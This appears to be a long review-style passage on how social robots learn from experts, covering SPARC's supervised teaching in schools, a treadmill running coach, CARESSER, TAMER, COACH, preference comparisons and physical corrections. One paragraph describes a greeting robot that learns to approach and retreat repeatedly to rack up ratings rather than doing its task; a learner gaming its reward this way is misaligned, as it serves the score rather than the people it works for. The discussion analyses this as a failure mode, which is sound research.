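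The teacher can confirm the robot's suggested action, cancel it or choose a different one. If she does nothing, the robot carries out the suggestion after a short delay. This rule is meant to reduce her work as the robot improves. She has to cancel many suggestions while they are bad, but can mostly just watch once they are good. To make the robot autonomous, the engineers replace the tablet with a program that accepts every suggestion.

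The veto has a drawback that DAgger avoids. When the teacher cancels a bad hint, the algorithm learns not to offer that hint in that situation. But the hint never reaches the child, so the robot gets no example of how to win back a child who has been put off by one. It can then face that situation for the first time after the teacher has gone. This probably matters little in a short game where the child moves on within seconds, but it could matter more in a course of therapy, where one bad session affects the next.

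### What the robot remembers

Each entry in SPARC's memory contains an action, the features of the situation that mattered, and a reward. The features are numbers between 0 and 1. The teacher marks the relevant ones on the tablet when she selects an action, and the algorithm ignores the rest for that entry. The reward is 1 if she selected or confirmed the action and −1 if she refused it.

Winkle, Lemaignan and colleagues (2020), in *In-Situ Learning from a Domain Expert for Real World Socially Assistive Robot*, who adapted the method for a running coach, give a formula for how closely a remembered situation x matches the current one x′:

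Δ = 1 − (1/n) Σ (x′ᵢ − xᵢ)²

where n is the number of features. For each action, the algorithm finds the entry with the highest Δ and multiplies it by that entry's reward. The action with the highest result becomes the suggestion if it exceeds a threshold, which the algorithm adjusts as the memory grows.

In Senft and colleagues' study, a child feeds animals on a touchscreen. Suppose, with invented values, that a mouse's energy is 0.3, its distance from the wheat is 0.8, and "recency", which jumps to 1 when the child feeds an animal and then fades, is 0.2. After the child feeds the mouse, its energy is 1.0, its distance from the wheat is 0.1, and recency is 1.0. The memory holds four entries.

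| Action in memory | Features the teacher marked | Reward | Score before the mouse eats | Score just after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move the mouse close to the wheat | energy 0.2, distance 0.9 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.36 |
| Congratulate | recency 0.9 | 1 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| Encourage | recency 0.6 | 1 | not the closest match | 0.84 |
| Encourage | recency 0.1 | −1 | −0.99 | not the closest match |

For the first entry, the differences before the meal are 0.1 and 0.1, so Δ = 1 − (0.01 + 0.01)/2 = 0.99. With a threshold of 0.9, the robot suggests moving the mouse towards the wheat before the meal and congratulating the child after it. It doesn't suggest encouragement before the meal, because the teacher refused it in a very similar situation. The algorithm doesn't represent time explicitly, but its suggestions come at the right time because recency decreases as time passes.

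The method relies heavily on the teacher marking which features matter. If the formula averaged over all 210 of the school robot's inputs, a change from 0 to 1 in the only relevant feature would lower the match by 1/210, or less than half a percentage point, and the robot might congratulate a child who had just lost an animal. When the teacher marks only that feature, the same change lowers the match from 1 to 0.

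### Three hours of teaching in two primary schools

The 2019 study tested SPARC with 75 children aged 8 to 10 at two schools in Plymouth. Each child played a game about food webs, in which ten animals lose energy and the child has to drag them to their food to keep them alive. A small humanoid robot, a NAO, sat across the touchscreen from the child. Most of its 655 possible actions would move a particular animal relative to something else on the screen, and the others included praise and reminders of the rules.

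The researchers divided the children into three groups of 25. The first group had a passive robot that explained the game and then gave no help. The second had a robot that learned from child to child under the teacher's supervision. The third played with the same robot after it had finished learning, with no teacher in control. Each child played four rounds and took a knowledge test before, halfway through and afterwards. The teacher was a psychology PhD student who knew neither the hypotheses nor how the algorithm worked, though she later became an author of the paper. She taught for a little over three hours, or about seven and a half minutes per child.

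In one logged minute with the 23rd child, the robot made eight suggestions. The teacher confirmed two, four times told the robot to wait, and twice chose a different action. One of those times, she had the robot move a mouse close to some wheat, and six seconds later the child fed the mouse. Near the start of the minute, she turned down a congratulation, then selected one herself a second and a half later, just after the child had fed another animal. She may only have wanted to wait for the right moment, but the algorithm would record a refusal and an approval of the same action in nearly the same situation.

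After training, the autonomous robot matched her timing. Senft and colleagues measured how many seconds after the child's last successful feeding each kind of action came. They compared the two robots using Bayes factors, here the probability of the data if the timing differed divided by their probability if it was the same. For all five kinds of action that occurred often enough to test, the factor was between 0.13 and 0.21, so the data were roughly five to eight times more probable if the timing was the same. This is good evidence, but it covers only the time since one type of event, and two robots could match on that while acting in different situations.

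The robot did not match how often the teacher used each action. The frequencies of four of the five kinds of action differed clearly between the supervised and autonomous groups, with Bayes factors above 20. *LEADOR* later calls the frequencies similar, but the original counts don't support that. Senft and colleagues suspect that the nearest-neighbour memory caused the mismatch, since an entry that resembles many situations will produce the same suggestion repeatedly. The teacher's behaviour may also have contributed. According to *LEADOR*, she noticed that the robot seldom started certain actions and used them more towards the end to make sure it would learn them. Her later choices therefore differed from what she would have done for the child alone.

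Children discovered more of the correct animal-food pairs with either active robot than with the passive one, and the autonomous robot did as well as the supervised one, but the children's test scores did not improve more. The study measured each child's gain as a fraction of the possible improvement from the first score to a perfect score. The average gain was 0.12 with the passive robot, 0.11 with the supervised one and 0.14 with the autonomous one, and the Bayes factor of 0.15 is evidence of no difference. Either the extra discoveries taught the children little, or a short test soon afterwards missed what they had learned.

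The comparison also doesn't establish how much the teaching achieved. A robot that pushes animals towards their food gives away answers, so it might raise the number of discoveries no matter when it does this. Senft and colleagues acknowledge that a hand-written policy, or even a random one, might have done no worse than the one the robot learned. The experiment shows that someone who is not a roboticist can teach a robot to behave acceptably in an afternoon's worth of play, but not that this works better than having an engineer spend an afternoon writing rules.

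### The work that did not go away

The numbers of suggestions the teacher accepted, suggestions she cancelled and actions she selected did not change noticeably over the 25 children. Senft and colleagues had expected her to accept more suggestions over time and to cancel and select fewer actions. She gave a more favourable account in her diary. She wrote that she cancelled everything in the first few sessions to avoid inappropriate suggestions, then paid the suggestions more attention, and from about the twelfth session let the robot carry out many of them. She found the robot easy to control by the end and could type notes while supervising, but she still tended to cancel suggestions "even when they are valid".

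Senft and colleagues blame the pace of the robot's suggestions. At eight a minute, the teacher has seven or eight seconds to consider each one while also watching the child and planning her own next move. Under that pressure, cancelling is the safe choice. The pressure is worse because the robot treats silence as consent, so she has to react to every suggestion she hasn't had time to consider.

*LEADOR* reports that in both of the studies behind it, the experts were still rejecting many of the robot's suggestions when training ended, yet thought the robot did well when it acted on its suggestions unsupervised immediately afterwards. One explanation is that the experts had been rejecting good suggestions, because there were too many or because they had something else in mind. If so, the rejection rate overstates how poor the robot's suggestions were, and its memory contains many refusals that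 had nothing to do with whether the action was good. Another explanation is that people become more lenient when they are no longer responsible for each action. The published results cannot separate the two. A researcher could test them by waiting some weeks, then asking the expert to rate a mix of the robot's suggestions and the expert's own choices without knowing which were which.

Suggestions might also change what the expert does. A teacher who sees "encourage" on the tablet may encourage a child she would otherwise have left alone, and the robot then stores her approval as her own judgement. *LEADOR* raises this possibility but has no data on it. Testing it would require comparing the supervised group with a matching group in which the same teacher operated the robot without suggestions.

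### A coach for people learning to run

Winkle and colleagues used the method outside the classroom and for much longer. Their robot, a Pepper with a touchscreen on its chest, stood beside a treadmill and led people through Couch to 5km, a British health service programme that builds up from short runs to 30 minutes of continuous running in 27 sessions. The programme sets when to walk and when to run. The robot had to learn the social side of coaching, which is dull but hard work for both coach and runner when the runner spends half an hour on a treadmill without music.

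A fitness instructor helped design the robot in six sessions totalling 12.5 hours over five weeks. The researchers filmed him leading a mock training session. He also tried out a draft of the tablet interface and wrote many of the robot's lines. He and the researchers chose actions such as praising, joking, saying how much time was left and telling the runner to speed up, each in a positive, challenging or sympathetic style. One learning algorithm chose the type of action and another chose the style. Both used 20 features, including heart rate, speed relative to the runner's average, progress through the session and scores from a personality questionnaire. Two of the features came from a camera that tracked the runner's mouth. The treadmill's vibration probably blurred the image as people ran faster, so the researchers dropped both features and retrained the robot on the other 18.

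Ten people joined the study and nine finished it. Over 11 weeks, each runner first alternated between a robot that the instructor was teaching and one that followed fixed rules he had helped to write. They then trained only with the robot being taught until it was ready to work by itself. By the study's schedule, the instructor taught the robot in 13 to 17 sessions per runner, or 117 to 153 sessions across the nine who finished, which is far more teaching than the school robot received. The robot then led 28 sessions autonomously. The instructor stayed in the gym but let every suggestion through.

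Winkle and colleagues conclude that the robot learned what to do and for whom, but not when to do it. When it acted alone, its mix of actions closely resembled the mix it had used under the instructor's control. The instructor had singled out two runners as needing different handling, and the robot treated them significantly differently, while the rule-based robot treated them almost identically. This comparison illustrates the robot's ability to personalise, but it doesn't show how well the robot adapted to all nine runners, because the pair was chosen for its contrast.

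The timing failed because the robot never stopped making suggestions. Its memory contained no examples of staying silent, so it could not select silence as an action, and raising the threshold automatically didn't help. The researchers had already limited the robot to one suggestion every ten seconds to spare the instructor. For the autonomous sessions they extended this interval to 30 seconds, the same as for the rule-based robot, so a preset timer determined when the robot spoke.

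The formula for similarity may explain part of this pattern. The coach's version averages over all 18 features, and eight of them, such as personality and usual activity level, stay the same for a given runner. Earlier examples from the same runner therefore have a large advantage, which would help the robot to personalise. The time since the robot's last action is only one of the 18 features, so even the largest change in it lowers the similarity by less than six percentage points. In SPARC, the teacher could have marked that feature as the one that mattered. The coach's algorithm also stored a reward of 0 when the instructor let a suggestion run without confirming it. The formula gives such an example a score of 0 however good the match, so an instructor who silently allows a good suggestion makes the robot less likely to offer it again in similar moments.

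The comparison with fixed rules is the best evidence that experts know more than they can write down. The instructor left jokes out of the rules because he could find no general condition for telling one, and a badly timed joke could spoil a session. He also left out instructions to speed up, which might be unsafe. He used both through the tablet, at moments he judged suitable. But these additions also gave the taught robot a larger repertoire. Runners who said it was more encouraging or gave more accurate feedback than before may have been responding to the greater variety as well as to better choices. Winkle and colleagues present these comments as preliminary, and nine runners and one instructor are too few to support a firmer conclusion.

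### From two robots to a general method

*LEADOR* turns the two studies into a five-step procedure. Researchers first work out the problem with the people it affects, then design the interaction and choose a robot. In the third step, engineers and experts agree on what the robot can do, what it can sense and how the expert will teach it. The engineers then build this system, and finally the expert teaches the robot in the place where it will work. The robot's behaviour therefore comes from the expert, whereas designers of social robots have long consulted experts early and then left engineers to program the behaviour.

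Partway through the gym study, the instructor asked for a cool-down at the end of each session. The engineers added one more instruction to walk, and the instructor taught the robot how to behave during the cool-down over the following sessions. A policy trained on a fixed set of recordings would have needed new data and retraining.

The procedure requires more programming than a Wizard-of-Oz study, and possibly more than a set of written rules. It also has a limitation that comes from the studies it is based on: no educators helped design the school robot, and neither the children nor the runners took part in the design of the robots they used. *LEADOR* suggests that in some settings the end user could be the teacher, for instance an older person who shows a care robot how to help at home. That would remove the need for a separate expert, but also the protection an expert provides.

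In *Introducing CARESSER*, Andriella, Torras and colleagues (2022) added a fourth requirement to the three that Senft and colleagues had set for a learning robot, that it should reduce the therapist's work. They therefore moved the teaching to the beginning. A therapist in Barcelona first led each of 22 patients with mild dementia or mild cognitive impairment through six rounds of an exercise in which they had to find five of 15 numbered tokens and put them in order. He also filled in a questionnaire about what each patient would probably manage. The software used the rounds and the questionnaire to simulate the patient and work out a policy for the robot, which then led six more rounds. After each of these, the software revised the policy based on how the patient had done.

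The robot could choose among seven levels of help, from telling the patient it was their turn to handing over the right token. That is far fewer than the school robot's 655 actions, and health professionals had agreed on all seven in advance. The therapist sat behind the patient and rated the robot's choices from 1 to 5, but he no longer approved each one. His average rating rose from 3.51 in the first round to 4.77 in the sixth, with little change after the fifth.

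The ratings may have risen because the robot was learning or because the therapist was getting used to it, and the study had no robot with a fixed policy to tell the two apart. The robot had also copied this therapist's habits, so his high marks mean that it helped patients much as he would have. Patients made fewer attempts with the robot than with the therapist, 9.4 on average against 11.6, but they all worked with the therapist first and the robot about a week later. Andriella and colleagues think a practice effect is unlikely, given the patients' memory problems and their familiarity with such exercises, though the study's design cannot rule one out.

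Like the running coach, this robot did not learn when to act. The researchers set it to wait for the therapist's average waiting time. Of the three robots, only SPARC's learned timing from its teacher, and only its teacher pointed out which features each decision depended on. The three studies differ in many other ways, so this pattern is only suggestive, but the formula gives a reason to expect it.

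CARESSER requires less of the therapist's attention during the robot's sessions, but it needs a full set of sessions beforehand. That is worthwhile for a patient who will do the exercise every week for a year, but not for a child who will meet the tutor only once. The study also did not show how much time a clinic would save, because the therapist was still in the room watching every exercise.

### What teachers think the robot has learned

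One expert taught each of these robots, so nobody knows how well other teachers would do. Most will not know how the algorithm works and will teach according to what they believe the robot has understood. Dallas and colleagues examined this problem in a preliminary review of 20 studies selected from the 195 references of a single survey. They sorted the robots by how soon learning followed teaching. Some learned nothing from the interaction, some learned once after it ended, and others updated after each attempt or more often. They then considered how the same process would have looked to the teacher.

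Teachers are easily misled about what a robot is learning. In several of the studies, the robots learned nothing but used prepared gaze or movements that looked responsive. Their teachers exaggerated gestures and changed the timing of their demonstrations as if the robots were learning. When a robot learned only after the session, teachers could not see which examples it still lacked and tended to repeat similar ones. In one experiment, when the robot merely changed position between demonstrations, participants placed more importance on giving it varied examples, and it learned better.

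SPARC should do well by this standard because each suggestion shows the teacher what the robot has learned so far, but the diary suggests that this doesn't always work. The teacher paid little attention to the suggestions for the first three sessions, and later she continued to cancel ones she knew were good. The information was on the tablet, but in a form that required her to decide immediately.

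Dallas and colleagues argue that the gains in the studies they reviewed depend more on when the robot gets human input than on how much it gets. In some of the experiments, the robot asked for help at selected moments, which reduced redundant demonstrations and the teacher's workload. A social robot could do the same by consulting the teacher only when it finds no close match in its memory. But it would then carry out its confident mistakes without asking, and a veto is meant to catch those mistakes. Showing fewer suggestions while still requiring approval for each would preserve the veto. The robot would also say less, which may not be a drawback because the school robot and the coach said a lot.

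Some of the reviewed experiments concern physical tasks such as stacking objects, where a teacher soon finds out if she is wrong about what the robot has learned. If she thinks it has learned to stack and it hasn't, the stack falls over. A camera can check the result, and the robot can try again with the same objects, whereas a failed attempt with a person might upset them. The teacher of a social robot gets no such correction. When a child solves the next problem after a hint, the teacher doesn't know whether the hint helped or the child was about to solve it anyway, and the robot stores her approval in either case.

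## Learning from people's ratings, choices and corrections

People can judge a lot of behaviour that they could not produce, for example by tapping approval on a tablet. Nikola, an android from the Japanese research institute RIKEN, has 35 separately controlled movements. Few people could work out the settings for a convincing smile, but almost anyone can pick the better of two smiles. Judging also takes no skill with a robot's controls, and the learner can end up better than its teacher. In *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017), people trained a program to play an Atari bowling game by rating it for 15 minutes, and the program often scored higher than the person who had trained it.

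A judgement, however, contains much less information than a demonstration. Senft and colleagues' school robot had 655 possible actions. A teacher who selects the right one rules out the other 654, but if she rejects a suggestion, she rules out only that suggestion. Her selection provides up to log₂ 655 (about 9.4) bits of information, compared with at most one bit from a yes or no. Researchers therefore try to learn as much as they can from each answer, usually by fitting a *reward model*, a learned estimate of the missing reward function.

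### Rating the robot while it acts

Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) in 2008. A person watches the robot and presses a button to rate its behavior as good or bad. The software uses these ratings to learn a function Ĥ(s, a), which predicts how the person would rate action a in situation s. The robot takes the action with the highest predicted rating.

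TAMER doesn't add up future ratings the way reinforcement learning adds up future rewards. *Teaching Social Behavior through Human Reinforcement for Ad hoc Teamwork* (2018) explains that a person who rates an action already has its long-term effects in mind. A robot tutor therefore doesn't have to rely on a test twenty minutes later as its only reward, because a teacher who expects a hint to help next week can approve it within seconds. But if she is wrong about the hint, the robot learns her mistake.

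A robot that maximises the sum of its ratings can also learn to repeat a cycle of actions instead of doing its task. Suppose a greeting robot gets +1 for walking up to a visitor politely and −0.5 for backing away. Each round trip earns it 0.5, so it maximises its total by approaching and retreating over and over. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, cite earlier studies that found such cycles when a learner treated people's feedback as a reward.

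A rating always comes a little after the action it refers to, and by then the robot may be doing something else. TAMER deals with this by spreading each rating over recent actions. If h is the rating, training reduces the weighted error

w · [Ĥ(s, a) − h]²

where w is the probability that the person meant this action, given how long ago it happened. Warnell and colleagues assumed that any delay between 0.2 and 4 seconds was equally likely, which gives a window 3.8 seconds long.

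Suppose a robot tutor encourages a child for two seconds, gives a hint for two and a half seconds and then falls silent, and the teacher presses "good" half a second after the hint ends. The hint ran from 3 seconds to 0.5 seconds before the press, which is 2.5 seconds of the 3.8-second window, so it gets a weight of 0.66. The encouragement gets 0.26 and the silence 0.08. If the teacher was praising the encouragement, most of the credit goes to the wrong action. Such errors shrink over many ratings as long as the robot combines its actions in different ways. If a hint always follows encouragement, the robot can't tell which of the two the teacher is praising, however many ratings it gets.

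The bowling results show how quickly learning from human feedback can work. According to Warnell and colleagues, several standard reinforcement learning methods scored between 35 and 70 out of 270 after training that could take days. But a bowling game starts again after each bad throw, and the trainers all wanted the same thing.

### The same action earns praise and then blame

TAMER assumes that a given action in a given situation always deserves the same rating. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this by asking people online to train a virtual dog to walk to a goal quickly without crossing some green squares. They told each participant that the dog was either bad, alright or good at the task, and the dog behaved accordingly for two rounds. In the third round, every dog took the same mediocre route, and participants rated each step on a slider from −50 to 50.

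People gave the first step of that route an average rating of 9.8 if their dog had been bad, −18.3 if it had been alright and −10.8 if it had been good. Ratings varied a lot within each group, but the bad-dog group differed clearly from the other two. The groups rated the same step differently because people were rating the dog's improvement.

Reinforcement learning already has a quantity like this, the *advantage*:

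A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the total reward the robot can expect if it takes action a in state s and then behaves as usual, and V(s) is the total it can expect if it behaves as usual from the start. Suppose a child pauses, and Q is 8 for waiting, 5 for encouraging her and 2 for interrupting her (these values are invented). If the robot nearly always interrupts, V is about 2, so encouragement has an advantage of +3 and the teacher praises it. Once the robot nearly always waits, V is about 8, so encouragement has an advantage of −3 and the teacher objects to it. TAMER would try to fit a single number to both reactions.

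MacGlashan and colleagues' algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), uses each rating f to adjust the policy directly:

Δθ = α · f · ∇ log π_θ(a | s)

The gradient ∇ log π_θ(a | s) is the direction of change in the policy's parameters θ that most increases the probability of the action just taken, and α sets the size of the step. Praise makes the action more likely and blame makes it less likely. If the teacher does nothing, f is 0 and the policy doesn't change. This suits human teachers, who give fewer ratings as the learner improves. In SPARC, by contrast, the teacher's silence counted as consent.

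The researchers used COACH to teach a small wheeled robot five behaviours, such as following a ball, in under two minutes each. They also constructed a case in which TAMER goes wrong. They trained the robot to stay still when it saw a ball and to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. For staying still, they used many rapid button presses that added up to a high rating. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed still. The trainer rewarded this with one press, and the robot drove off. One press was a lower rating than TAMER had predicted for staying, so its estimate for staying fell below its estimate for driving. COACH avoids this because any praise strengthens the action. However, the trainer was one of the researchers and knew how the algorithm worked.

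*Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves that a version of COACH converges if people's ratings equal the advantage, which is how much better or worse an action is than the robot's usual behaviour. To give such ratings, a teacher has to know how the robot usually behaves, which she can only guess from watching it. Dallas and colleagues found that teachers easily misjudge what a robot has learned. A teacher who believes the robot has learned to wait, when it has only waited twice by chance, will start to withdraw encouragement too early. Because teachers take time to react, MacGlashan and colleagues matched each rating to what the robot had done 0.2 seconds earlier, while *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) found that a delay of just over a second worked for its task and trainers.

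### What people mean by a rating

People also use ratings for purposes that neither algorithm allows for. In 2006, Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal had people use rewards and punishments to teach a character in a virtual kitchen to bake a cake. The participants gave more rewards than punishments. Many also gave rewards in advance, for example by rewarding an object they wanted the character to pick up next. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*, Najar and Chetouani (2020) call this kind of advice about future actions *guidance* and use *feedback* only for comments on past actions. An algorithm that treats guidance as feedback will credit whatever the robot was doing at the time. Thomaz and Breazeal later gave people a separate way to offer guidance, and the character learned faster.

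It is also unclear how finely people should rate a robot's behaviour. A ten-point scale can convey up to 3.3 bits and a thumbs-up or thumbs-down only one, but the extra detail is useless if people choose between a 6 and a 7 at random. Yu, Aronson and colleagues compared the two in 2023 using online raters and a robot task. When people rated the same behaviour again, they repeated their earlier answer less often on the finer scale, but the difference disappeared once the researchers counted nearly equal ratings as agreement. With a method to stabilise the scores, robots learned better from the finer ratings. The main advantage of a thumbs-up or thumbs-down is therefore speed, which matters if the rater has other work to do.

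### Asking for ratings or waiting for them

*A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) reviews how researchers collect such judgements for robots that work with people. The team, from the German Aerospace Center, screened 199 records from 2020 to 2025 and included 20. To qualify, a study had to involve real participants and measure effects on both the robot and the people.

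Ten of the 15 studies that the review classifies by size had fewer than 25 participants. An experiment with two groups of 12 has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 1.2 standard deviations, which is very large. Designs in which everyone tries both versions can detect smaller differences, but many of these studies could still have missed effects that would matter in use. According to the review, the participants in the larger studies did not represent the people the robots were for. Only one of the 20 studies measured trust, and one measured how safe people felt.

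Coroiu and colleagues then ran their own experiment in virtual reality. Participants sorted crates in a simulated workshop while a humanoid robot carried them to and fro. They gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to indicate whether the robot had kept enough distance from others. One group could open this question whenever they liked, while the other got a prompt after every third crate the robot delivered. Afterwards, everyone filled in a questionnaire about how safe they had felt.

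| | People chose when to rate | People answered a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Participants analysed | 23 | 21 |
| Ratings per person | 5.2 | 9.2 |
| Share positive | 78% | 93% |
| Increase in log-odds of a thumbs-up per unit of felt safety | 1.07 | 0.07 |

Among people who chose when to give a rating, those who had felt safer gave a larger share of thumbs-up, while prompted ratings had almost no relation to how safe people had felt. The two slopes differ by 1.0 (95% interval 0.13 to 1.9), which means that one extra unit of felt safety, on the study's normalised scale, multiplied the odds of a thumbs-up by a factor 2.7 times as large in the group that chose its own moments. The interval for that ratio runs from 1.1 to 6.7, so the true effect could be very small or very large.

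The interval is probably also too narrow, because the model behind this result treats ratings as independent, although one person's ratings tend to resemble each other. The researchers allowed for that similarity in their model of physical danger. The prompts may also explain part of the difference. They appeared just after a successful delivery, when people may have been inclined to approve, and 93% of the answers were positive, which left little variation for felt safety to explain. The researchers also excluded four people who gave no ratings, but a method that relies on people's feedback has to cope with those who don't give any.

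Coroiu and colleagues also suggest that volunteered ratings were more sensitive to physical danger, but their estimates do not support this, because the interval for the difference includes zero and the link between danger and disapproval was slightly stronger in the prompted group. The study also did not find a difference in mental workload, though the interval is wide enough to include a substantial one. The experiment gives some reason to let people choose when to rate a robot, but no robot learned from the ratings, so it could not show whether one would have behaved better as a result.

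### Choosing between two behaviours

Ratings are hard to interpret if people use the scale differently, as did the visitors who rated Song and colleagues' shopping-mall robot generously. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026) describes how this problem led robotics researchers to move from absolute ratings to preference comparisons. People who mean different speeds by "slow" can still say which of two robots they prefer.

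The usual way to turn such choices into a reward model is the Bradley-Terry formula, which Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SPLC*, apply to robots in crowds. If R(A) and R(B) are the rewards of two behaviours, the probability that someone prefers A is

P(A ≻ B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[R(A) − R(B)]))

If two options have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. If one option's reward is higher by 1, its chance is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 73%, and if it is higher by 2, its chance is 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding 10 to every reward leaves these probabilities unchanged. Training adjusts the reward function R to make the choices people made as probable as possible, much as behavioural cloning does with a demonstrator's actions.

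*HAPI* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used this approach to improve Nikola's facial expressions. An earlier system had searched for good expressions with software that recognises emotions in human faces, but people gave poor ratings to the smiles that the software scored highest. For each of six emotions, the researchers therefore showed six people pairs of pictures from a varied set of 100 pictures of the android and asked which showed the emotion more strongly.

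A hundred pictures make 4,950 possible pairs. To avoid asking about all of them, the researchers used a sorting procedure that skips any pair whose order follows from earlier answers. In its standard form, it needs at most 573 comparisons for 100 pictures, or about 20,600 for six people and six emotions. Yang and colleagues don't report how many they collected. They report perfect agreement between the final rankings and the individual choices, but the sorting procedure guarantees this because it skips every comparison that could reveal a contradiction.

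They then trained a network to score each face so that the difference between two scores predicted people's choices. For each emotion, the android tried 300 expressions in about 20 minutes while the network scored them through a camera. Then 33 people online rated pictures of the best results. They rated the new faces higher than those from the earlier system for anger, happiness and surprise, with no significant difference for disgust, fear or sadness. For every emotion except fear, they also rated the new faces higher than faces that followed an expert coding system. The researchers attributed the exception partly to a faulty motor at the corner of the mouth.

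This is a clear success for learning from judgements rather than demonstrations, since nobody had to know how to move the motors. But the question put to the raters shaped what the network learned. They picked the stronger expression, so it learned how strongly a face shows an emotion. The score does not measure whether the expression suits the situation, so a robot that maximised it would give its broadest smile even to a child who had just failed a test.

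Yang and colleagues could let the android practise because making facial expressions at a camera harms nobody. Most social behaviour has to be practised with a partner, and a reward model doesn't supply one. Warnell and colleagues note that Christiano and colleagues' well-known 2017 method for learning from comparisons ran for about ten million steps in a simulator while people compared clips. Hilleli and El-Yaniv's *Deep Learning of Robotic Tasks without a Simulator* (2016) had already tried to avoid the need for fast simulation. It taught a program to steer in a racing game that could only be played at normal speed. The program first copied a human driver, then practised using a reward network trained on an instructor's "good" and "bad" labels. A second network detected dangerous situations and handed control to a safe policy, which greatly reduced crashes. A social robot, however, would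 need a network that could detect when it was about to offend someone.

Comparisons also take effort, so researchers try to ask fewer, better questions. In *CRED* (2026), 25 people answered six comparisons per task about a robot's movements on a tabletop or across a map. With carefully chosen questions, the system recovered the intended reward better than two other methods in most cases, and people found its questions easier to answer. But six choices between two options can distinguish at most 2⁶ = 64 reward functions. That may be enough to learn how someone weighs speed against energy use, but probably not to learn how a tutor should treat a child.

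Some researchers replace human raters with language models or written rules. Chen and colleagues use rules because, they argue, human annotators are costly and subjective. Their software compares two stretches of movement through a crowd and ranks one without a collision higher. If that doesn't settle it, the stretch that gets closer to the goal ranks higher, with a 0.7 to 0.3 split. Time spent too close to pedestrians shifts this split by less than 0.1, so the stretch with more progress always wins, however much the robot crowds people. The rules contain the designer's priorities, just as a hand-written reward formula would, but make them harder to see, and human judges might not share them. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared robot movements. In some comparisons, most of them preferred the movement that scored lower under the task's true reward, because the higher-scoring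 one looked clumsy.

### When half the raters want the opposite

The Bradley-Terry formula assumes that everyone shares one reward function and that disagreement is noise. Suppose 100 people compare a robot standing half a metre away with one standing two metres away, and 50 always prefer the nearer position while the other 50 always prefer the farther one. The fitted difference in reward is ln(50/50) = 0, the same as if nobody had a preference and their random choices had split evenly. The fitted reward therefore gives the robot no reason to choose one distance over the other, and either choice will be wrong for half the people.

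A middle distance doesn't solve the disagreement between people who want a robot to stand near them and people who want it far away. If half of them rank the distances near, middle, far and the other half rank them in reverse, every pairwise comparison splits 50 to 50. All three distances then get the same reward, even though the middle is nobody's first choice.

If 60 out of 100 people prefer the robot near, the learned reward for standing near exceeds the reward for standing farther away by ln(60/40), or about 0.4. A robot that maximises reward will then stand close to everybody, including the 40 who wanted more space, because it picks the higher reward no matter how small the difference. Collecting ten times as many answers would only make the estimate of that difference more certain. Comparisons also don't record how much the choice matters to each person, so someone who finds a close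 robot frightening counts the same as someone who finds a distant one slightly cold.

One remedy is to fit a separate reward for each person. If each person is consistent 95% of the time, the reward differences become 2.9 for those who want the robot near and −2.9 for those who want it far, and the robot can satisfy both groups. But every new person must answer questions before the robot knows how to treat them, which is hard to arrange with passers-by. Pooling people with similar tastes would reduce the number of questions if the robot can tell which group someone belongs to.

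One person's preferences can also be hard to capture in a reward function. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* gives the example of a user who prefers fast robots to slow ones and silent robots to talkative ones, but hates a robot that is both fast and silent because it startles them. A reward that adds a score for speed to a score for silence would rate that robot highest. A reward that scores each combination separately could rate that robot low, but would take more comparisons to learn. No reward function can represent circular preferences, in which someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, because R(A) would have to be greater than itself.

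### Pushing the robot or moving the furniture

A correction tells the robot what it should have done as well as that it did something wrong. When someone grabs a robot's arm and moves it, engineers can treat the new path as one that the person prefers to the planned path. Andrea Bajcsy, Dylan Losey and colleagues developed this idea in 2017. In a simple version, the reward is a weighted sum of features φ, such as speed and distance from objects, and each push changes the weights w:

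w ← w + α[φ(corrected path) − φ(planned path)]

The robot gives more weight to features that the push increased and less to those it decreased. But one push changes many features. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) give the example of someone who drags a robot arm away from a laptop, which also moves it away from the edge of the table and lengthens its path. The robot might conclude that the person likes long paths. An earlier method tried to limit such mistakes by updating only the weight of the feature that had changed most.

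Ngui and colleagues propose keeping the robot's movement fixed and having the person move the objects around it, in virtual or augmented reality, until the movement becomes acceptable. Because the robot's path and the arm's posture don't change, only the moved object can explain the correction. In one test, a cup stood beside a laptop, and the robot had to learn to avoid only the laptop. None of the models learned this from corrections to the robot's path. When the corrections moved the laptop, one model learned it well, while others avoided too wide an area. The researchers made all the corrections themselves, so the study doesn't show whether ordinary users would think to move the laptop.

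The same idea could help with social navigation. Someone who pushes a robot away from two people talking doesn't show whether the robot was too close to one of them or about to pass between them. In a virtual scene, the person correcting the robot could turn the two people away from each other without changing the robot's path. Nobody has yet tested this.

People can also make corrections in words. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) combined comments from 12 participants correcting a simulated robot arm with demonstrations that experts had recorded on a real one. Its method kept working through a series of corrections, while the alternatives got worse as they picked up irrelevant features. In *Pack It My Way*, Kotapati, Gao and Lin (2026) had 12 people correct a packing robot either through a human operator or by speaking to a simple voice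 system. The system turned "3 cm from the fragile object" into a rule that the robot could apply again after the objects had moved. Results were similar for two of the three kinds of preference, although 12 people are too few to show that the methods are equally good. More participants considered the human operator reliable.

All of these robots handle objects. A teacher can't physically correct what a tutoring robot says, but she can replace a sentence before the robot says it, as SPARC's teacher did. An algorithm could store the replacement as a preference comparison in which her sentence is preferred to the robot's.

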